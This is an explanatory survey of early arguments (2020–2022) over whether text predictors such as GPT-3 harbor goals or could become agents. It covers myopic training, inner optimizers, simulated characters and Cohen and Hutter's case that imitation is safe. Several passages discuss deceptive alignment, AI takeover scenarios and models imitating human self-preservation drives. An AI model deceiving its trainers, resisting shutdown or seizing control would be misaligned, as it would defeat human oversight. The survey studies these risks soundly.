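# Early arguments that next-token predictors could harbor or become agents, 2020 to 2022

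## How text predictors work and what was disputed in 2020

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest such model, which was trained only to make these predictions. Many people saw it as a tool that produced text on request and had no goals. Others suspected that a good enough predictor might contain an agent, behave like one, or become the working part of one. They debated this between mid-2020 and the end of 2022, and much of the argument depends on how these models learn and how software generates text from their predictions.

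### Prediction, loss and sampling

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

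One-step probabilities of this sort are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". In the textbook's example "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, spell out a consequence: for any distribution over texts, however it arose, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. The remark that a model "only predicts the next token" therefore puts no ceiling on what it could output in principle. A letter by someone with a ten-year plan has next-token probabilities like any other text. Whether training will actually find a predictor that gets them right is a separate matter, on which the chain rule has no bearing.

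Training lowers a number called the loss. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "all", the toy model's loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. If "the" then follows "all", it adds a loss of 0.26, and the total of 1.08 is minus the logarithm of the 0.34 above. Lowering the average loss over a body of text therefore raises the probability that the model gives to the text as a whole. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, lowers the loss by making small changes to the model's weights, batch after batch.

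In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen described what a model learns as its loss, or prediction error, falls. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. After that, harder skills bring much smaller improvements. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that guesses the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. People score about 0.7, and Branwen inferred that closing the remaining gap would require most of what we call intelligence, including an understanding of other people's intentions. Branwen admitted that, before GPT-3's results came in, this argument had seemed too much like a conjuring trick. It shows what a very low loss would require but doesn't establish that training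 will reach it.

The training text is fixed, so at every position the model receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier. If the text reads "thanks for all" and the model put most of its probability on "the" after "thanks for", it still gets "all" as input for the next prediction. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The model never receives its own samples during this training, and its outputs cannot alter the text that determines its later losses. Safety researchers call such training myopic because it scores each prediction separately and gives no credit for any effect on later ones.

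To generate text, a short, ordinary program runs the network on a prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, the network should give a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin". Almost any language task can be posed this way, as a text to continue. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy model's probability for "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

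During generation, the model's output becomes its input, which never happened in training. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) discusses a common worry that early mistakes pile up because the model has had no practice with its own predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86%. The sampling loop also makes it harder to say what "the model" does, because each run of the network outputs only a list of probabilities, and the appearance of a continuing speaker comes from running it repeatedly on a growing text.

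### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it has 96 layers of computation and takes in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly three or four pages. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, made up 60% of the training mix. Another 22% came from pages the team collected by following links, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia. The team favored higher-quality text, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered web archive. The training text came from a vast number of people writing for many different purposes.

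GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

In 2020 GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token. Later fine-tuning teaches such a model to follow instructions. The model is first trained on instructions paired with good responses, then rewarded, often through reinforcement learning, for whole responses that people prefer. Its training therefore no longer consists only of separate predictions on fixed text.

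### Tools and agents

An agent, as the term is used here, is a system that picks its outputs for their expected effect on some outcome, and would pick others if the effects changed. A tool AI answers or computes when asked and does not itself pursue outcomes in the world. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver may ignore. In his view, tools and agents can share the same calculation, which finds the action that would maximize some parameter given the available data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky argued that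 programmers could build even very powerful AI as a tool by leaving out the instruction to execute, and that this would be far safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute replied at length in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called the proposed system a planning "Oracle".

GPT-3 revived the question because it matched only half of this picture. It produced text when prompted, and no programmer had given it an aim in the world. But Karnofsky's case for safety relied on a scoring step that programmers could separate from the rest of the program and display. Nobody had written such a step into GPT-3, which used 175 billion learned numbers to turn a prompt into probabilities. Its output was also different. Google Maps shows the route that scores best, whereas a text predictor shows what a writer would probably have put next, which may be a sound plan, a bad joke or a lie. Karnofsky had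 seen no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a tool, but there is an obvious reason to expect it from a predictor of human writing, since people often trick one another in writing.

Brown and colleagues noted, as one limit of their method, that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better understood as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They suggested reinforcement learning as one possible supplement.

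### Five separate claims

People who said that GPT-3 or a successor "might be an agent" could mean any of five things. Both they and the people who denied it often switched between these meanings without saying so.

One claim is that the model represents agents, because representing what a writer wants and believes helps it predict what the writer will put next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) defends a version of this claim but concedes that models sometimes fail to infer those goals and beliefs. Representing a goal is also different from having it, just as a biographer can know what Napoleon wanted without wanting the same things.

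Another claim is that the model contains an optimizer. This worry is about the mechanisms that training produces, whatever the text is about. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents. That objective might be just to predict the next token well, or it might be something its developers never intended.

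Another claim is that a predictor comes to influence its own data. If people act on its predictions, or if its output enters the text it is later trained on, the model could end up producing text that makes the future easier to predict. This can't happen within a single ordinary training run, because the training text is fixed, so anyone making the claim has to explain how the model's output would affect its training.

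A fourth group of writers saw the characters a model writes as the agents. A prompt that opens a story or an interview implies a speaker, and the model supplies the speaker's words. *Agentic Language Model Memes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed thinking of a language model trained on internet text as containing a collective of agents that suitable prompts can call up. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, gave an example in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. If the prompt introduces Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continues as Sarah and praises science, but if it introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 continues as Bob and criticizes it. An aim that comes and goes with the prompt is hard to attribute to the network as a whole, though it may still shape everything the model writes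 in one conversation.

Finally, the agent might be the system that people build around the model. Ordinary software, called a wrapper, can give the model a goal, store its earlier output as memory, and carry out the commands it writes. The philosopher David Chalmers described this possibility in the same collection when he wrote that GPT-3 was perhaps an engine that could drive many agents.

These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. A wrapper could turn a predictor into a working agent even if the network did no search, as long as the text it produced amounted to sensible plans. A network could represent the motives of every character in a novel and use them only to predict the next line. Evidence for one claim may not support another, and the remedies also differ. Someone worried about an inner optimizer will want to change the training or inspect the network. Limiting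 what the software can do with the model's output makes more sense for an agent made of model and wrapper, and keeping that output out of the training text makes more sense for self-influence.

### Where and when the debate took place

Most of the argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on its companion site the Alignment Forum, which publishes research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Posts there drew long comment threads, which contain some of the best objections. Philosophers contributed essays, and a few papers addressed parts of the question. Since hardly anyone outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3's weights, the participants reasoned mainly from the training procedure and samples of text. They often wrote about "GPT-N", an imagined, much larger successor trained the same way.

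The main dates are these:

- May 2020: OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and in June it began to give selected users access to the model.
- July 2020: The philosophers' collection with the essays by Chalmers and Askell appeared.
- Summer 2020: LessWrong writers discussed what could go wrong if people asked GPT-N to write alignment research, and *Agentic Language Model Memes* put forward its picture of a collective of agents.
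- September 2020: Contributors to the Alignment Forum debated whether next-token training would favor an optimizer inside the model.
- January 2022: OpenAI released InstructGPT, a line of GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions. From then on "GPT-3" could mean either a base model or something with further training.
- September 2022: The pseudonymous writer janus posted *Simulators*, a long essay that treats such models as simulators of characters.
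- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a fine-tuned character, the helpful assistant, became the form in which most people met a language model.
- December 2022: *Language Models as Agent Models* appeared.

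## The view that a text predictor has no goals of its own

Many people who tried GPT-3 in 2020 concluded that it had no goals, some because of its behavior and others because of its training. Later writers added that nothing inside the network seemed to direct what it did, and that a good imitation of people should do roughly what people do. People who held this view generally accepted that GPT-3 could write the words of a character with goals, but they denied that the model had a goal of its own, which would carry over from one prompt to the next.

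This view is separate from the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* traces to Bender and colleagues in 2021. That comparison is about understanding, and a system could understand a great deal without having any goals of its own.

### How GPT-3 behaved

In July 2020 David Chalmers wrote, in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent". It seemed to him to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text, and he compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. Still, he credited it with at least a weak form of intelligence, judging by its behavior, and was open to the idea that it might be conscious.

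In an essay in the same collection, Amanda Askell wrote that GPT-3 lacks a coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts because it learned its patterns from text by many different agents. In her Sarah and Bob prompts, GPT-3's apparent opinion of science reversed when one sentence changed. GPT-3 kept nothing between prompts except its weights, so any lasting goal would have to be in them. Such a goal could affect both Sarah's lines and Bob's, but neither continuation shows any sign of one.

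Chalmers's phrase "beyond completing text" leaves room for a single goal, predicting well. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog essay about janus's work, argues that GPT lacks even that goal. A human asked to predict a text as accurately as possible might call a librarian, whereas GPT just runs its calculation. The contrast is real, but GPT-3 had no way to call anyone. A fairer test would give a predictor some way to improve its accuracy and see whether it used it.

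Gwern Branwen thought that people overstated the importance of the model's lack of identity. A prompt can supply an identity with an opening such as "Hitler says", which takes about four tokens by Branwen's rough count, and every further line of text narrows down who is speaking. Circumstances then determine much of what the speaker does. Almost anyone who woke up as a chief executive would deal with the problem that a subordinate had just brought in, because the decisions on which people differ most came earlier. A model that switched among many similar speakers might therefore look from outside like one person pursuing one project.

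Branwen's reply shows that shifting identity doesn't prevent steady, goal-directed text within one conversation, but not that the goal belongs to the network. Chalmers has since moved toward a similar position. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people chat with as at least "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, but he identifies each one with a thread of conversation and its memory, not with the underlying model.

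### What the training rewards

Behavior can mislead, so some people argued from the training procedure. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post from July 2023, contains a careful version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The training text is fixed, whatever the model predicts.
2. A prediction can therefore raise or lower the loss only at its own position.
3. Training never rewards a prediction for making later text easier to predict, or for any other effect on the world.
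4. A model shaped only by this training has had no incentive to learn to steer.

The difference from reinforcement learning is visible in the formulas. Next-token training lowers

L(θ) = −Σₜ ln p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and the tokens x come from the fixed training text. Reinforcement learning on whole responses raises

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y),

where y is a response that the model might write and R(y) is its reward. In the second formula the weights also determine how often each response occurs. An early token can earn credit because it leads to a response with a high reward.

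Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who commented on the post, described a toy case in which one token makes the following one easy to predict. For illustration, suppose the next token in the training text is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". After "yes", the following token is always the same, so a trained model predicts it with no loss. After "no", it is one of eight equally likely tokens, for a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. An accurate model has an average loss of 0.69 at the first position and 1.04 at the second, or 1.73 in total.

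Suppose a model tries to steer toward the easy case by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss at the first position rises to 1.20, while its loss at the second stays at 1.04 because half of the training texts still continue with "no". The total rises to 2.24. Steering would reduce the total loss only if training scored the second token on text the model had sampled itself. Then "no" would come up a tenth of the time, the second loss would fall to 0.21, and the total would be 1.41.

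The word "myopic" can overstate how narrowly training focuses on the next token. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out, training favors modeling the future when this helps predict the next token. To predict a strong player's next chess move, it helps to work out how the opponent might respond. Training also favors preparing for later tokens. In a transformer such as GPT-3, the computation at one position can use results from earlier positions, and gradient descent adjusts the earlier computations to make them more useful later. If capacity is limited, the network may predict the next token slightly less accurately in order to predict later ones better.

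The post reports informal experiments that blocked this kind of adjustment in four models and compared them with four ordinary ones. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the adjustment reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, though the post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence. So training does reward useful preparation inside the network, but it never rewards an output's effect on what happens next. The post calls such training "consequence-blind".

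Steps 1 to 3 hold for ordinary training on human writing. Step 4 is weaker, because a model could still steer without being rewarded for it. In the toy case, training penalizes steering, but only in predictions on the training text. When people later sample from the model, it continues its own output, sometimes in situations unlike anything in the training data. Two models with the same training loss could behave differently there. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model, since training might still produce an inner optimizer with longer-term aims. Step 1 also fails if the training data includes text that models wrote or influenced, which makes self-fulfilling predictions possible.

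Even a perfectly consequence-blind predictor could write dangerous text. If it predicts people who seek power, its output will include actions that would gain them power. The post treats this as a separate problem, because someone who built a faithful simulator would still have to get it to produce well-behaved characters.

### Whether anything stands behind the roles

Branwen instead pictured GPT-3 as always working on one large task, which is to infer from the prompt which of the internet's many writers it should be and then play that part. On this reading, its lack of a fixed personality is what one would expect from a good actor, but the actor would still be an agent with the single aim of playing its roles accurately.

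The pseudonymous writer janus, who had used GPT-3 extensively, disagreed and saw nothing in it coherent enough to count even as a "puppetmaster" or "shapeshifter". Janus's evidence was that GPT-3's skills were uneven. In one test, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English and 50% of the time when the prompt contained ten worked examples. The success rate was 76% when the prompt was written in the style of Python documentation, with no worked examples.

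The Python-style prompt gave no extra information about how to sort. In janus's view, GPT-3 had learned to sort short lists but failed to use the skill under the other prompts. An actor intent on accuracy would use everything it knew in every role. Yet some of GPT-3's characters lacked knowledge that others had and that would clearly have made them better imitations.

This is better evidence than the Sarah and Bob prompts, because a skilled actor would also switch opinions on cue but would have no motive to sort numbers badly. GPT-3 could have been imitating careless people, which might explain part of the gap because documentation contains fewer mistakes than ordinary writing, but few people would missort five numbers nearly three times out of four. The blogger whom janus was answering suggested instead that GPT-3 might have no general sorting skill, only compressed memories of many programming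 tutorials, which a Python-style prompt would activate.

Poor performance is also compatible with a single role-player of limited ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this point about later models in *The Persona Selection Model*, using the example of a story character who says water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Similarly, a model could try its best to play a part and still play it badly. In addition, janus expected the disunity to shrink as models grew. The sorting results are therefore evidence against a capable, unified agent inside GPT-3, but much weaker evidence about GPT-N.

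A short LessWrong post from 2022 applied the same view to GPT-N. Its author held that such a system would simulate goal-directed characters but would not "want" anything and would not kill anyone by default. The author was unsure whether a sufficiently powerful predictor might become an agent but leaned against it, mainly because treating GPT-3 as an agent did not work well, which is again an inference from a weaker system. However, the author suggested that developers could probably get from GPT-N to artificial general intelligence fairly easily, by fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning or having it improve itself.

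The dispute continued after GPT-3. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, contrast two pictures of today's AI assistants. In one, the network is a "masked shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which plays the helpful assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the assistant is a person inside the simulation. The monster is more sinister than Branwen's actor, whose only aim is to play its parts well, but both are agents behind the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. In a summary of the work, Anthropic also asks whether later fine-tuning, which GPT-3 never had, adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

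### What a good imitation of people would do

The arguments so far try to show that nothing in the predictor has goals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind instead argue from human behavior. They consider imitation learners, which are systems trained to do what a person would do in a given situation. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took over and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts, and anyone could tell it apart from a human. Since training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from people, any account of it causing a catastrophe needs careful support at every step.

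Cohen and Hutter then rebut several such stories, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that this planning subroutine would find that controlling people serves its ends, and act on that. Cohen and Hutter answer first that human planning is decent but a bit lazy, so predicting it does not require a planner that looks for the best possible use of all available resources.

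Their second answer concerns what a planner does, which is to take in a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions cause, and return a list of actions. Suppose the simulated person wants to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The planning subroutine might return an excellent series of keystrokes, but no computers will exist until someone sends the emails and pays the bills. The predictor uses the list only to help predict the person's next words. For the plan to take effect by itself, the subroutine would have to be working on a different problem, in which the available actions were to write values into the memory of the computer it runs on. People don't plan in those terms, so the network doesn't need to pose that problem to imitate them.

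This argument is a good answer to the idea that a planner inside the network would break out on its own. It is weaker once the plan appears in the output. If the model predicts an email that the simulated person would send, and software sends it, the plan takes effect outside the model. Whether the result is safe then depends on how closely the plan resembles a human one.

Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2008 about the part of a predictor that decides what to think about. This part would aim for accuracy, and controlling the world's resources might help it do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part could explain all its experience with a simple model in which its choices affect only the current computation, until the prediction is output. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world is more complicated and explains nothing extra until such an effect has occurred.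 The predictor may contain a great deal of information about the Earth without ever representing its own choices as events there.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested in 2019 that "do X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a human would", so a learner might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter object that the learner has to account for all of its data, including people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper but don't seize the world's resources to get it right. In a 2022 short story, Branwen raised the possibility that a model might come to treat its own output as the story of an AI takeover and continue it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author could describe such a takeover only in outline, because no human knows how to carry one out.

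They also consider deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimizer behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterward. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. They remark that a rock could do that, so training should tend to replace the optimizer with something simpler or more useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

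One objection to the central argument is that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. History therefore provides little evidence of what a person with that power, or an imitator of that person, would do. This objection weakens the point about extinction less than the point about control, because it is easier to imagine a person who would rule everyone than one who would want everyone dead.

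Another difficulty is that predicting text can take more than human ability. The 2022 post on GPT-N assumed that each simulated speaker would be at most about as intelligent as the smartest human in the training data. On that assumption, a model that understood physics better than any physicist would never report what it knew, because no human writer would. But some text records things its writer could not have worked out, such as the results of an experiment or the moves of a chess program. Predicting these correctly also lowers a model's loss, so its abilities may exceed the human level even if most prompts call for human-level answers.

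A more serious problem is that an imitator can drift into unfamiliar situations, where it may stop resembling people. Cohen and Hutter had studied this themselves, with Nanda. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) notes that one mistake can lead to completely different events from those that would have followed if the human had been acting all along. Their remedy is an imitator that can ask the human demonstrator what to do, and needs to ask less often as it learns. For this imitator, they proved a limit on the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the human in charge. A base model that samples text has no demonstrator to ask, so the proof does not cover it. For such a model, the claim that a good imitator won't take over the world depends on the model remaining a good imitator in situations it has never encountered.

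Imitation may also give a model human motives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen (2026), think it plausible that training on human writing leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They warn that human-like drives could be dangerous when combined with superhuman abilities, and they propose a predictor that estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing text as a person would. Its training would also prevent the effects of its deployed outputs from influencing how later versions turn out. They are trying to deliberately create the indifference to consequences that the myopia argument attributes to ordinary next-token training.

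Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation covers only systems that imitate, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and two co-authors, 2025) classifies all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents, with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive base model. The safety argument covers GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it, but not the assistants that developers later built from such models.

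## The view that predicting people requires modelling their goals

Cohen and Hutter expected a good imitator of people to behave roughly as people do. But people have goals and make plans to achieve them, and several writers argued that a model cannot predict human writing well without working out the goals of the people who wrote it. On this view, goals enter a text predictor through the writing it learns to predict, even if no programmer writes them in and training does not reward any effect on the world.

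### The pretraining thesis

Gwern Branwen set out the best-known form of the argument in 2020, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and called it the "pretraining thesis", after the next-token training that comes before any fine-tuning. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Easy regularities come first. Spelling and common associations, such as "Washington" near "Jefferson", turn up everywhere, so a model learns them quickly and its loss falls fast.
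2. Between 1 and 2 bits per character, its samples sound human for a few sentences. The mistakes that remain are of another kind: a character who was alive is dead ten sentences later, or an essay wanders away from its conclusion. Fixing one of these problems improves the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.
3. People manage about 0.7 bits, which leaves a gap of more than 0.4. The cheap regularities have run out by then, so the rest has to come from causality, common sense and an understanding of other people. Branwen's example is a dinner at which a dozen people scheme for power as they talk. A reader who knows what each of them wants can better predict the next line.
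4. A model that predicted as well as people do would therefore have to understand what people understand, including one another's aims.

Branwen summarized this as "the last bits are deepest" and drew an analogy with human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but people differ in rare decisions, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in jail. A tiny improvement in average performance may matter a great deal if it comes from those rare cases.

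Branwen thought the logic was sound but had doubted that training would get that far. In his view, the subtle cases might require more text than exists, or vastly larger models. The architecture might be unable to learn abstractions, or a model might keep learning facts and surface patterns indefinitely. The estimate for humans is also uncertain. Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed upcoming characters, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character of English, and at the upper end the gap in step 3 disappears.

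GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss kept falling along the predicted curve. Branwen put the loss at about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for GPT-3, and projected 1.24 for a successor with a thousand times the computation. But the first number is in bits and the other two use natural logarithms. In the same units as the others, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter than to the half that Branwen reported. These losses are also per token, so they can't be compared directly with the human figure of 0.7. Branwen admitted not knowing which abilities a further drop would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

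### A sum over possible authors

Probability theory shows how an author's goals could help with prediction. Let *a* stand for a possible author, complete with beliefs and aims. Then

P(next token | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next token | a, text).

The first factor is the probability that *a* wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that *a* would continue with that token. By Bayes' rule, P(a | text) is proportional to P(a) × P(text | a), so an author gains weight when they would be likely to write the text.

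Suppose a passage about a vacuum cleaner comes from either a salesman or a critic, and the two are equally common. The salesman would have written the text so far with probability 0.8 and the critic with probability 0.2. (Real probabilities would be far smaller, but only their ratio matters.) The probability that the salesman is the author is therefore 0.8. If the salesman would write "buy" next with probability 0.9 and the critic with probability 0.1, the predicted probability of "buy" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

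A model that ignored the clues about authorship would predict 0.5. Its average loss on texts like this one would be 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the model that predicts 0.74, so training favors using the clues. Knowing the author for certain would reduce the loss to 0.33.

Sampling a word also changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible authors. If it samples "buy", the salesman's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.97. A model can start by giving substantial probability to two authors with opposite aims and be writing as one of them a few words later. Some researchers explain in-context learning the same way, except that the model infers an unknown task instead of an unknown author.

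The formula holds for any way of sorting authors, even by shoe size, so it can't prove that a network sorts them by goals. But goals affect what people write far more than shoe size does, so a network gains more accuracy by tracking goals.

### Two objections from nostalgebraist

In the Alignment Forum debate of September 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that a language model gets no reliable information about who wrote a text or for whom. Even someone who could guess what any given person would say next would not know which person was speaking. A byline is only more text and can be false, as nostalgebraist showed by typing John Maxwell's name above words that Maxwell had not written. A text signed "Julius Caesar" might come from the Roman general or from someone who uses the name online. For dialogue in a novel, it is unclear whether the novelist or the character should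 count as the author.

Maxwell, whose post started the debate, replied that the name in the byline still makes it far more likely that Maxwell wrote the passage. People make useful judgments from clues like this, and in principle a language model could do the same.

Maxwell's argument is stronger, because the formula requires only weights for the possible authors, not certainty about which one wrote the text. If the vacuum cleaner passage carries a critic's byline, and such bylines are four times as common on critics' texts as on salesmen's, the critic and the salesman become equally likely authors. The prediction for "buy" then falls from 0.74 to 0.5. The model can account for forged bylines in the same calculation.

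The objection is stronger against the idea that the model follows an author's plan. While several authors remain possible, the prediction blends them, so it gives "buy" a probability of 0.74, which neither the salesman nor the critic would. Writers also try to tell readers things they could not have guessed. For both reasons, nostalgebraist compared predicting text to predicting the weather, where even an excellent forecast is soon little better than guesswork.

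A second objection, made by nostalgebraist (2021) in *larger language models may disappoint you*, was that a model can lower its loss by compressing material it does not understand. Someone who can't follow Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry can't summarize it, but can still shrink the file with an ordinary compression program. Similarly, a model might use what it knows of spelling, grammar and stock phrases to store huge numbers of passages compactly, then predict by averaging over those most like the prompt. Its text would look more and more purposeful while the model learned little about people's goals. nostalgebraist accepted that a large enough model would eventually have to understand the material or stop improving, but thought that models still had a great deal to gain from memorizing first.

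The pretraining thesis does not establish what a model has learned when it is only partway to human-level prediction. Researchers have to run experiments on the model to find out.

### Andreas's case that models represent authors

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, brought the experimental evidence together in *Language Models as Agent Models* in December 2022. Andreas claimed that models of the time sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of people mentioned in the text, and that these representations affect the model's output as a person's state of mind affects what the person says.

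The terms come from a standard account of agents. A belief is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and a desire is a ranking of possible futures. From the two together, an agent forms an intention about how to act. An author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, which leads to an utterance U. The probability of the utterance is

P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I),

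with the sum running over every combination of B, D and I. It is the sum over authors again, with each author's mind divided into parts. The training text contains only the utterances, but a model can predict them better if it recovers some of what lies behind them. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person with this odd belief would believe.

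Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors another, and O-type authors both, including any contradictions between them. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than GPT-3's, to predict them. The articles were not labelled by author type.

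The trained network wrote articles that each kept to one author's beliefs. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to identify the author's type. It did so with 98% accuracy from the fifth token of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type. The network as a whole had no consistent view of the toy world, and Andreas denied that it was an agent. The experiment also didn't test whether the network could model goals, because its simulated authors had only beliefs.

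For real text, Andreas relied on published work. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable, with 92% accuracy, and the researchers could make generated reviews positive or negative by fixing its value. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues studied two models, BART and T5, on text adventures and laboratory instructions. Their probes recovered the state of objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, even where the text only implied it. After the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

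The evidence about desires came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. Two other prompts changed that figure without revealing any answers. One attributed the model's answers to a careful Professor Smith and raised the figure to 58%, while the other contained conspiracy theories and lowered it to below 20%.

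This last result is weaker than the others because it involves only outputs. Mentioning the professor may simply elicit a style of writing in which true sentences are common, and nobody checked whether the network internally represents a wish to tell the truth. The earlier studies did examine internal representations, but those were of an attitude to a product and the contents of a beaker, which are much simpler than the scheming at Branwen's dinner. Andreas's samples include a story in which Syd eats a colleague's lunch and hides the theft with food from a vending machine. They came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so they are poor evidence about next-token training alone.

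*Language Models as Agent Models* opens with an example in which a tuned language model, writing as someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, said that she always made it for them as a child. Andreas suggested several causes for such errors. The training text doesn't label authors' intentions, and systems that have to discover hidden variables without labels often settle on wrong ones. A context of a few thousand tokens is too small to hold everything a person believes and wants. A language model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas planning programs typically search through many branches for as long as the problem requires. The model can get more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but these take up space in the context.

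### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. In their classic test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. A child passes the test by predicting that Sally will look for the ball in the basket.

*Neural Theory-of-Mind* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 1,342 questions of this sort, each with two possible answers. GPT-3 got at most 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, although it correctly answered 90 to 100% of factual questions about where the object was. On a separate set of three-choice questions about everyday motives and reactions, it scored 55%, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often mixed up the participants. For example, when Aubrey had babysat Tracy's children to earn money, GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up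 for a vacation.

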